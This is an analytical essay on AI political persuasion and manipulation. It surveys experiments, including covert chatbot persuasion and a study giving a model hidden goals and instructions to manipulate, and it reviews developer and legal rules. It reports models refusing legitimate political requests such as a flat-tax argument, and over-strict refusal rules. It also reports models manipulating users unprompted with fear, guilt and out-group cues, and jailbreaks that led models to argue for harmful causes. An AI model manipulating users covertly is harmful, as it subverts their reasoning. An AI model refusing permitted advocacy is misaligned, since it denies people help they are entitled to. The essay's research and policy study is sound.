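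Some evidence suggests that people were doing more than counting. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, yet the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

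An experiment on conspiracy beliefs also counts against the idea that AI persuades through sheer volume. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told one version of their model to be as brief as it could while staying persuasive. Its conversations were about half as long as the standard version's and contained about a third fewer claims, but belief still fell by 13.8 points, and the researchers detected no loss of effect. A short, relevant rebuttal may be enough when someone has already explained what they believe and why.

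On the other hand, participants in the 2026 experiments were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. They may still have been thinking, since hardly anyone can check a statistic in the middle of a chat. But rational persuasion requires evidence that the listener can examine and reject, and in a fast conversation listeners may be able to do that only in principle.

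### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compare hidden and open persuasion most directly, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

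Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because users don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

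This is awkward for anyone who wants to restrict manipulation by defining it as hidden influence, the definition that requires the fewest judgements about politics. Such a rule would forbid the chatbot that moved opinion by 1 point and allow the conversation that moved it by 21.

However, the two treatments differed in more than secrecy. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert chatbot could discuss it only if the user brought it up, which people asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets may rarely do. To measure the added effect of secrecy, researchers need to keep the conversation the same and vary only what people know about it.

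*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to that design. Its experiment used 60 British policy positions, most of them chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them in the 2025 experiments. Before the chat, some participants saw a card disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. This disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. Smith and colleagues similarly found that exposing a model's tactics made it much less effective at steering people towards a hidden objective. In the work on conspiracy beliefs, however, disclosing the aim made no detectable difference.

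So secrecy can make a conversation more persuasive, though a secret campaign may achieve less than an open one because it gets fewer chances to argue. A disclosure rule would remove some of the persuasive power of the most persuasive conversations, but not all of it, and perhaps not even most.

Unintended slant also seems to have little effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model explicitly told to argue for one side clearly moved people towards that side. When the model merely discussed the subject, the researchers found no effect, and they could rule out any effect large enough to meet their own threshold for mattering.

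Someone worried about covert influence can reply that a real operation would run for longer than the eight-week experiment. If the effect kept accumulating at the same rate, it would reach 6 or 7 points in a year. The experiment gives no reason to expect that, and users might get bored or suspicious first. But a real operation could also choose its audience better, such as by targeting people with weak opinions in a few close constituencies.

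A covert chatbot could also reach more people. In a country where 40 million people use a chatbot, a shift of 1 point would change 400,000 answers. To match that, an open campaign with a 21-point effect would need to get about 1.9 million of those users to sit through a conversation. That would be hard but conceivable for a campaign, whereas whoever controls a popular chatbot already has the 40 million users. The open campaign's effect would probably also fade. If it shrank as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' follow-up, 21 points would become about 3, while a covert chatbot could keep arguing.

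A weak effect doesn't make covert persuasion acceptable, just as a fraudster whose letters fool only one person in a hundred is still a fraudster. The finding matters more to people who justify a ban by the size of the danger than to people who think secret persuasion wrongs its targets whether or not it works.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Velez and colleagues varied how open the persuasion was. Google DeepMind instead varied whether it instructed a model to use manipulative tactics. In the most detailed study of the subject in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

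They randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- *Explicit steering.* The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics to achieve it.
- *Non-explicit steering.* The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- *No AI.* Participants turned over cards with written arguments that favoured one side.

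The conversations lasted at least five exchanges and concerned public policy, investment or health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, and could then act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the investment experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two supplements. The researchers had invented all the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

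The table gives the share of people who ended up on the side the model or cards favoured, among those who began on the opposite side. The shares are calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards on policy, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The same was true for the petition, which about 40% of people signed after explicit steering, 39% after non-explicit steering and 34% after the cards. Donations to the campaign groups didn't differ significantly across the three conditions.

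The researchers measured how often the model manipulated people by looking for eight cues in its policy conversations: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, attacking an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, making false promises, pressuring the user to conform, and creating false urgency or scarcity. They chose these from El-Sayed and colleagues' list after consulting academic experts. Another language model then checked every response for the cues.

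The study found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of responses after explicit steering and 8.8% after non-explicit steering, so the model used some manipulative tactics without being told to. On policy, explicit steering changed at most a few more minds than non-explicit steering did. A filter that cut the rate of cues under explicit steering to the non-explicit rate would have removed most of the manipulation and left most of the persuasion.

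Results varied by cue. People were less likely to change their beliefs and take the actions the model was promoting in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations. A model might use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look useless even if it helped a little. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the findings are likely due to chance.

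The health experiments were the exception, and they make manipulation look less harmless. In them, the model told to manipulate changed more minds than either the version without those instructions or the cards. The version without those instructions did poorly, and participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody can tell whether manipulative tactics made the difference on health or the extra instructions just made the conversation livelier. In the investment experiments, instructions to manipulate also strengthened existing preferences more often.

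A larger limitation of the study, as evidence about the line between persuasion and manipulation, is that it didn't compare either version of the model with an open, honest argument. Both versions hid their goal, so anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence would say that both were manipulating people. Participants don't seem to have noticed the hidden goal. On policy, they gave the model without manipulative instructions an average of 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, though its job was to push them to one side. The version with those instructions scored 3.5.

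They also help to interpret the eight-week experiment. A model with a hidden goal could change many minds on policy when researchers put it in a conversation about that policy. This makes it more likely that the covert chatbot had little effect because it seldom got to argue, and less likely that secret persuasion is inherently weak. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the work, cautions that behaviour in a controlled study may not predict behaviour outside it.

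### Whether raters agree on what is manipulative

Enforcing a rule against manipulation requires a person or program that can recognise manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues checked their automated judge in three ways, and it performed much worse as the examples got harder.

The researchers first tested the judge on clear examples of each cue and clear examples without one, all labelled by two to five academic experts. It was right 94.8% of the time. They then collected up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, a set that included borderline cases but left out the obvious negatives. Two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples, and the judge matched the human labels only 57.3% of the time. When it flagged a cue as present, it matched the human labels about 70% of the time.

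Finally, experts labelled a small number of those difficult responses. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the automated judge, and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between the experts and ordinary people. The researchers correctly conclude that the judge agrees with the experts more than ordinary people do, but 0.15 is very low. Many researchers wouldn't rely on labels that scored below about 0.67.

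The cases were picked for their difficulty, so low agreement is unsurprising, and the small sample makes the exact figures unreliable. But a developer's reviewers would argue about cases like these, and a user whose leaflet was blocked could fairly ask whose judgement had counted. A ban is meant to protect ordinary voters' reasoning. If voters and experts can't agree on when someone is subverting that reasoning, a company that follows the experts will sometimes overrule the people it claims to be defending.

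Disagreement among raters would be even more serious if it followed party lines, but Akbulut and colleagues don't break down the ratings by the raters' politics. The closest evidence is about accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the Democrats and Republicans who reviewed the fact-checks both accepted the verdicts on average. But people may find it easier to agree that a statistic is wrong than that an accusation is unfair.

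The definitions can also produce politically uneven results. One of the American policies in the study was whether to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A common argument for ending it is that their coverage is biased. The cue for casting doubt on a user's environment includes raising questions about the validity of information from the news media. A rater who applied that literally would find manipulation much more often in the ordinary case for ending the funding than in the case for keeping it.

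Attacks on an out-group raise the same problem, because that cue includes scapegoating, as in the leaflet about high rents. These two cues are the most open to political disagreement, and they were also the two associated with changes of belief. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with failure to persuade. A developer that wanted its ban to reduce manipulation's effect on opinion would therefore have to concentrate on the cues where its judgements would be hardest to defend as neutral.

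### How much a rule on accuracy would catch

Defenders of a ban can reasonably reply that it would cover the most persuasive conversations, because those conversations contain false claims and most accounts of manipulation include misleading people, even when the speaker is open about wanting to persuade. People disagree less about whether a claim is accurate than about whether blame is unfair, so a developer could police accuracy with more confidence.

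It is less clear that the falsehoods amount to deception. A model told to provide as much information as possible may run out of solid facts and start producing doubtful claims, without anyone intending to mislead. By Klenk's account, a model trained to use whatever persuades, true or not, would still be objectionable. Someone who thinks manipulators must intend the error could call the same claims careless mistakes. A developer can avoid this dispute by requiring accuracy for its own sake, as the law does with some commercial claims.

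Requiring a model to be accurate took away most of its power to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues described earlier. They also found that a later correction could reverse the damage, and that one powerful model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. But conspiracy theories usually have few accurate facts to support them, whereas both sides of a normal policy dispute have plenty, so a model could replace a false claim with a true one.

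Even if the false claims weren't replaced, the loss might be modest. Suppose a fifth of the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation were false. Deleting them would leave about 30, more than twice as many as the slowed-down models made when they tied with the champion debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less so. Checking individual claims would also miss a misleading omission like the one in the attack advert. A comment in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) also mentions the risk of such omissions.

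A ban on manipulation that included a strict accuracy rule would therefore cover some of what makes models persuasive but leave much of it untouched. Models could still produce fast, well-informed, honest advocacy. A free-speech critic would consider that the right outcome, while someone who fears AI's persuasive power itself would consider it a gap in the policy.

### How far these effects are from severe harm

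AI's power to persuade is considerable by the standards of political campaigning. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2025 research, puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

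On OpenAI's abandoned 2023 scale, a model that beats champion debaters in conversation is presumably above Medium, the level of ordinary human work. Whether it has reached High depends on what "country-wide change agent" means. It is nowhere near Critical, which would mean getting almost anyone to act against their own interests, because the shift was about 13 points out of 100 and mostly gone within months. The extra generosity towards Save the Children had also disappeared when the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later.

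The experiments also give the models willing listeners, whom campaigns have to compete for. Participants were paid and typically stayed for a quarter of an hour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to this technology, and that there is still no evidence of it working on that scale outside experiments. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, and a one-point shift could easily disappear in the noise of an election. Still, if AI persuasion were comparable to a biological weapon, its effects should be easier to find.

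None of this comes near the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's current definition of severe harm. A small shift in a close election might have consequences on that scale, but a good speech might too. The experiments don't test the more direct route, in which a model persuades one official or guard to do something disastrous, and their findings on opinions about railways and gifts of less than £1 are poor evidence about it either way.

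Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe a more gradual threat. If both sides in a dispute use the same few models, the companies that supply them could tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a small example from preparations for the experiment on disclosure. Asked to argue for a flat tax even if it raised taxes on people with lower incomes, GPT-5.6-terra refused in five of ten test runs and offered a comparison of tax policies instead. The better models become at honest persuasion, the more a refusal like that disadvantages the side that doesn't get the help.

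## Rules that try to restrict manipulation without judging opinions

AI developers and lawmakers have written rules meant to limit manipulation without anyone having to decide which opinions are acceptable. These rules are based on factors such as whom a message targets, how many people receive it, whether the speaker hides their identity and how much harm it could cause. Rules that staff can apply without political judgement often block a lot of honest speech, and narrower rules usually require more judgement. A ban on invented speakers comes closest to avoiding both problems.

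### Messages aimed at particular people

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 bars models from providing political content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Neither users nor businesses that build products on the models can override this rule. OpenAI allows persuasion for a broad audience, whatever the cause, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The table lists the spec's main examples.

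| Request | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech for Candidate X | Write it |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse, and offer help with a letter that isn't personally targeted |
| Posts that use economic anxieties to stir up 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain against the government | Refuse, and offer posts about personal finance and the economy for a broad audience |
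| A letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans | Refuse |
| Advice on turning Indian voters against their government | Refuse |
| Arguments to change the mind of a man who is thinking of voting for Candidate X | Give him relevant information and the general case for Candidate Y, but don't tailor the persuasion to him |

The rule's wording is neutral, since a letter asking the same men to oppose abortion bans would also count as a targeted message. The rule is easy to apply to the letter to the neighbour, because the user has stated the tactic. A more careful user would ask for a friendly letter without using the word "insecurities".

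Refusing to write the letter about abortion is harder to justify. Nothing in the request mentions fear, weakness or deception, and a pastor might want to send such a letter and believe every word of it. OpenAI says it restricts help with messages for specific audiences out of caution as its models become more persuasive. The rule refers to manipulation, but in this example choosing an audience is enough to trigger it.

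Campaigns often write to particular audiences: to pensioners about bus fares, to nurses about hospital staffing and to Somali-speaking tenants in Somali. On a strict reading of the rule about targeting, a model should refuse to help with any of these if the aim is to change political views. On a looser reading, it should refuse only if the message manipulates people. But then the model has to decide whether a warning that pensioners will lose their bus passes informs or frightens them, a decision the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

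What counts as "a broad audience" is also unclear. India has more than 900 million registered voters, yet OpenAI treats them as a target rather than a broad audience. A speech for Candidate X is presumably also aimed at one country's voters. OpenAI may have had foreign interference in mind, but an Indian citizen who wants a new government could type the same question.

### The man who asks for his own view to be changed

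In OpenAI's example, a man thinking of voting for Candidate X is 41, has two young daughters and cares about how AI will affect the country. He asks the model to change his view because he wants to test his beliefs. OpenAI would count a flat refusal as a mistake. It would also object if the model simply began explaining why Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy, because anyone could then get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

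The loophole is real, because the model can't check who is typing. A campaigner could describe a voter in the first person and paste the answer into a message to him. But OpenAI's recommended answer does little to close the loophole. The model is supposed to suggest what the voter might consider about AI policy and what might interest him as a parent, then give the general arguments for Candidate Y. A campaigner could combine these in a minute. He could also leave out the personal details and ask for the best case against Candidate X on AI policy, which the rule allows.

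A sincere user, like the meat-eater who asked for the case against eating meat, has a strong interest in hearing the arguments, but he gets a less direct answer than he wanted because someone else might lie. He loses little, since he still gets the general arguments, but the protection everyone else gains seems even smaller.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) provides some evidence of what the public thinks. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around limits on speech, including political content. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, but declined to loosen its limits on tailored content. It argued that people who judge one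 answer at a time may not consider the effects of tailored messages sent on a huge scale.

The point about the survey is fair, but it supports a rule about scale better than one about targeting, because a tailored letter from one neighbour to another isn't dangerous just because a million such letters would be.

OpenAI kept the commitment behind the targeting rule when it reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One of the "red lines" in the older version was that OpenAI would not let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged. He judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

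### Campaign messages in bulk

OpenAI also has rules for its customers, which look much stricter. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using its services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. The previous version, from October 2025, contained the same words (OpenAI, 2025).

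A ban on campaigning, read literally, would forbid the speech for Candidate X that the Model Spec permits. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* removes most of the conflict by defining political campaigning as making or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, suggest slogans, write internal memos or analyse polling data. The campaign may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, texts or robocalls, decide which voter should get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. OpenAI also forbids separate versions of a message for different groups of voters, even if a person checks each version before sending it.

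The council candidate can therefore get her speech against the bypass, but if the bypass is on the ballot, she probably can't get the same arguments as an email to 5,000 residents. The email is no more manipulative than the speech, and OpenAI doesn't suggest it is. The company says it limits some campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI".

Applying this rule takes little judgement about politics or honesty. It covers every party, and ordinary users as well as official campaigns. It would also stop a party from running the kind of fact-filled chatbot that was most persuasive in the experiments, which a ban on manipulation alone might allow.

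But the rule achieves this by blocking honest persuasion. A party chatbot that disclosed who it worked for and made only accurate claims would still break it. The challenger whose volunteers wanted a model's help to write 500 personal letters would break it too, so the rule could favour incumbents, as a ban on all political persuasion could.

Someone must still judge what counts as "scaled". OpenAI gives no number, so a volunteer writing to forty neighbours can't be sure whether the rule applies to her. A published limit, such as 1,000 recipients, would settle most cases without anyone reading the message. Opening several accounts would be an easy way around that limit, but it is also an easy way around the present rule.

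The help page also doesn't define lobbying. A mass email about a carbon tax that isn't on any ballot falls outside the definition of campaigning, but may still count as lobbying if it asks readers to contact their representatives. OpenAI can also grant particular partners exceptions to its usage policies. Its main example is national security, and it has announced no exception for a campaign. If OpenAI let one party send bulk messages, it would have to offer that party's rivals the same terms to stay neutral.

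Anthropic had a similar ban on campaign and lobbying content until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. It said the blanket rule had hindered legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. Under its current election rules, described earlier, a campaign can ask Claude for an honest email to the whole town. OpenAI would count that email as scaled messaging.

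Anthropic's approach blocks fewer honest messages, but someone has to decide which campaigns are deceptive. OpenAI's rule largely avoids that decision because it blocks bulk messages whether or not they are honest. A critic who mainly fears companies judging political arguments might prefer OpenAI's rule, while one more worried about losing useful tools would prefer Anthropic's. Users benefit somewhat from the difference, since a campaign that one company turns away may be able to use the other's tools.

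### Invented speakers

Bans on influence operations depend on a fact about the speaker. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company acts against people who mislead others about the source of AI-generated content, including through coordinated campaigns. OpenAI also forbids fake endorsements, fake letters from voters and other astroturfing, which makes an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support.

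A rule against writing public comments from invented people is about as close to a viewpoint-neutral rule on political speech as a developer is likely to get. Suppose one account asks for 200 comments opposing a bypass, each from a resident with an invented name, job and family. The developer can see that the residents don't exist without judging whether the bypass is a good idea, and the evidence would be the same if the comments supported it.

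A broad version of the rule would still block valuable speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a case about a woman who had opposed a school tax, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. People who criticise a dangerous government often need to hide their names. Read literally, a ban on concealing the origin of AI-written text could even apply to a candidate who delivers a model's speech as her own, which OpenAI plainly means to allow.

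A rule against inventing speakers would be better than one against concealing who is speaking. A dissident who signs an article with a pen name doesn't mislead readers about how many people agree with her, but 200 invented residents would, as would a chatbot that pretends to be a voter's doctor. The narrower rule would still need exceptions for novels, satire and classroom examples, though these are usually easy to recognise when the user explains the purpose.

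The main weakness of these rules is that evidence of manipulation is hard to find. If the person behind the 200 comments uses 200 accounts, each request looks like one resident asking for help, and the developer has to look for patterns in payment details, timing or wording. Investigators also choose which patterns to pursue, so a company could apply a neutral rule mostly to operations from countries its government dislikes. OpenAI has regularly published reports on the operations it finds since February 2024, so outsiders can see whom it has caught, but they can't tell from the reports whom it didn't look for.

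### Recruitment to violence

Some rules concern what a message is meant to achieve. OpenAI forbids content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas promoting violence. Its models should refuse to write a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS, even with a disclaimer at the top, but they may explain how such pamphlets work and describe the warning signs of radicalisation.

This rule fails the test of swapping sides, because a model may write a pamphlet against joining ISIS but not one for joining. Almost nobody would call that unfair. A developer can restate the rule as a ban on recruiting for violence in any cause, which treats a jihadist and a white supremacist alike. Most critics of persuasion thresholds could accept it, since it restricts only a small class of political messages.

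A government would have less freedom to write such a rule. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that American governments may punish advocacy of violence only if it is both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A pamphlet that praises armed struggle in general would usually be protected, so a developer that refuses to write it is making a choice the law leaves to private companies.

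The hard part is deciding which violence counts as extremist. People disagree about armed resistance to dictators, and governments' lists of terrorists are a poor guide to what later generations will think. The United States kept Nelson Mandela on a terrorism watch list until 2008. A developer that relied on such lists would be substituting a government's political judgements for its own. Refusing to write recruitment material for any armed group would be more even-handed, but it would also turn away people fighting a murderous regime.

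FAR.AI's test, mentioned earlier, shows how well models keep to this kind of limit. In each trial, one model has instructions to persuade a simulated user over several turns, and another judges whether each message attempts to persuade. The topics range from harmless opinions through conspiracy theories and political controversies to acts that nearly everyone considers harmful. In the test, many leading models often argued for harmful things, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) could make them do so more often.

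Separating the topics is useful in its own right. A model's safeguards have failed if it argues for terrorism, but it may be working as intended when it argues for one side of a political controversy. A developer that combined both in a single score for "harmful persuasion" would reward a model for refusing lawful political requests. With separate scores, the developer could aim for refusals on terrorism and equal help for both sides of political controversies.

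### Severe harm as the dividing line

Google sets its limit much further from everyday politics. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities are enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

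A model has to meet all of these conditions, so writing good leaflets or moving opinion by several points in a survey experiment isn't enough. When a model approaches the threshold, Google assesses the risk and plans a response. Possible safeguards include monitoring, action against accounts, user verification and training the model to refuse. In deciding whether to release the model, Google may also consider whether a rival's model can already do the same thing with weaker safeguards.

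Google also recommends that companies protect such a model from theft at the same security level as models that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It doesn't recommend a higher level because, it argues, harm from manipulation would come more slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse, so very costly security isn't worth the loss to innovation. This resembles Brandeis's argument that people can answer bad speech when there is time to reply. OpenAI's fifth criterion, on instantaneous or irremediable harm, concerns much the same thing. Google treats slower harm as a reason to limit the cost of security, but it still includes manipulation in the framework.

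Limiting the threshold to severe harm answers a large part of the free-speech objection. The threshold wouldn't apply to ordinary op-eds, sales pages or speeches about a bypass. Because it concerns manipulation, a model persuasive only because it gave good reasons shouldn't reach it. It would affect far fewer legitimate speakers than OpenAI's 2023 High level.

However, the definition doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so someone has to identify them. For investment and health, two of the subjects in Google's experiments, people can describe the harm without taking sides. Google could count the deaths if a model talked thousands of diabetics out of using insulin, or estimate the losses if it started a run on a healthy bank.

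Severe harm is harder to define in elections. Suppose a model helps a party win by systematically deceiving voters. Google could count the deception itself as the severe harm, and the rule would then apply equally to any party that did it. But Google would have to explain how much deception is severe when there are no deaths or financial losses to count. If it instead measured the harm by what the new government does, a company would be deciding which election results are disasters.

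A severity threshold moves much of the judgement from individual messages to the people who set and apply the threshold. That is an improvement, because they make fewer decisions and could publish their reasons. They still have to use judgement, and Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent. Once a model has crossed the threshold, some of the safeguards will also apply to individual requests, which raises all the earlier difficulties again.

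### European and Californian law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative systems. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with other parts of the Act. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

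| Text | Influence covered | Harm required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | Prohibition, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | A large-scale ("systemic") risk | The developer assesses the risk and reduces it to an acceptable level |
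| SB 53 | No general category for manipulation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, from one incident | The developer publishes how it assesses and manages the risk |

Article 5 has several conditions, and a regulator must establish all of them. A chatbot that posed as a doctor and talked a patient out of taking insulin would probably meet them all, because it would use deception, impair the patient's decision and cause significant harm. A chatbot that posed as a neighbour to win a vote would also use deception, but it is hard to say that someone suffers significant harm by voting for the other party. The harm condition therefore keeps regulators out of most political arguments, but it also leaves some clearly dishonest campaigning to other laws.

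The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This resembles the view that manipulation means playing on a weakness, but the list is closed, so a regulator can't treat a trait as a weakness just because someone exploited it. The ban also applies only above a threshold of significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative.

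The definition in the code of practice is much broader. It includes persuasion as a method, and a change of belief can be enough without any change in behaviour, so its scope depends almost entirely on the word "distortion". An honest campaign that changed millions of minds would presumably not distort anything, but a cautious developer might measure persuasion in general and so recreate OpenAI's 2023 category. The breadth matters less than it would in Article 5, because developers have to manage a risk and no one is banning a message. The code probably also explains why OpenAI and Anthropic cover manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators.

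SB 53 gives AI developers little reason to police persuasion. It defines catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the size of the losses, and by three causes: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a model escaping its developer's or user's control; and a model committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or the equivalent of certain crimes, including theft by false pretences. The definition could therefore cover a model that tricked people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, but not one that swung an election.

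California's definition is the easiest of the three to apply without taking a political side, because fraud is already a crime and courts know how to calculate financial losses. The definition also comes close to the suggestion that developers should list specific wrongs and drop the general idea of manipulation. People who think AI could destroy a democracy without killing anyone will find it far too narrow.

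### Whether models follow the rules

A carefully written rule has little value if models don't follow it. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against the rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *SpecEval*. A language model wrote 20 test requests for each rule, and other models judged whether the answers complied. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 74% according to its main results. It scored below its average on the rule against manipulating political views.

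GPT-4.1 could have scored low without producing propaganda, because a model can break OpenAI's rule by refusing too much as well as by helping too much, as the example of the man with two daughters shows. The score doesn't distinguish between the two. With 20 requests, a score of 70% would also have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The judges sometimes applied a rule so literally that they missed its purpose. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to give CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for only generic advice. They may have read "manipulate" too literally as well.

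The models and the rules have both changed since then. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o followed the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests used 596 prompts to cover 225 separate parts of the document, an average of fewer than three per part, so the results provide little evidence about any single rule. The prompts also represented simple, everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model.

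An overall compliance score also can't show whether a model's mistakes favour one party. Developers could check this by giving the model matching requests from opposing campaigns, as suggested earlier.

### Labels and appeals in place of refusals

A developer can also let people say what they want and give the audience more information. OpenAI attaches records of origin to the images its products make, has been adding an invisible watermark, and offers a public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI. These measures apply equally to every cause and don't stop anyone from making a picture. But they show only that an AI system made the image, not who is behind it or whether it is misleading. They also don't help with text, which most of the experiments on political persuasion used.

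In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, OpenAI introduced a measure stricter than a label but milder than a refusal. If someone asks for a picture that shows election interference or might discourage people from voting, its models draw a cartoon instead of a realistic image. The user can still make a political point, and people are unlikely to mistake the cartoon for a real photograph. The measure may still affect parties unevenly, since a party that often complains of election fraud will get more cartoons than one that doesn't.

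Instead of banning campaign chatbots, a developer could let a party run one if the party told voters whom the chatbot represented and let them read its instructions. In the disclosure experiment described earlier, showing people the instructions made the chatbot less persuasive, so the condition would have some effect. The developer could enforce it by checking what the party displays, without assessing the party's arguments. Honest parties would keep the tool but lose some persuasive power. Dishonest parties might switch to a model without such conditions, though they could also do that under a ban.

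OpenAI lets people appeal if they think it has enforced its policies wrongly. But if a campaign loses its account ten days before an election, winning an appeal two weeks later is too late to help it in that election, so appeals about political speech would need short deadlines. A private decision also helps only the person who appealed. If the company published its decisions with names removed, a tenants' group whose leaflet blaming landlords was blocked could check whether a leaflet blaming immigrants was allowed.

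Publication has drawbacks. Users may not want their drafts made public even without their names, and detailed explanations would teach people who run influence operations how to avoid detection. A developer could withhold the details until after the election, and could explain what was wrong with a message without revealing how the developer's systems found it.

None of these alternatives would work for every rule. Correctly labelling an ISIS pamphlet doesn't stop it from recruiting people, and a successful appeal can't recover a pensioner's lost savings. Labels work best where the audience has a right to hear the argument and mainly needs to know whom to distrust, as in most political campaigning.
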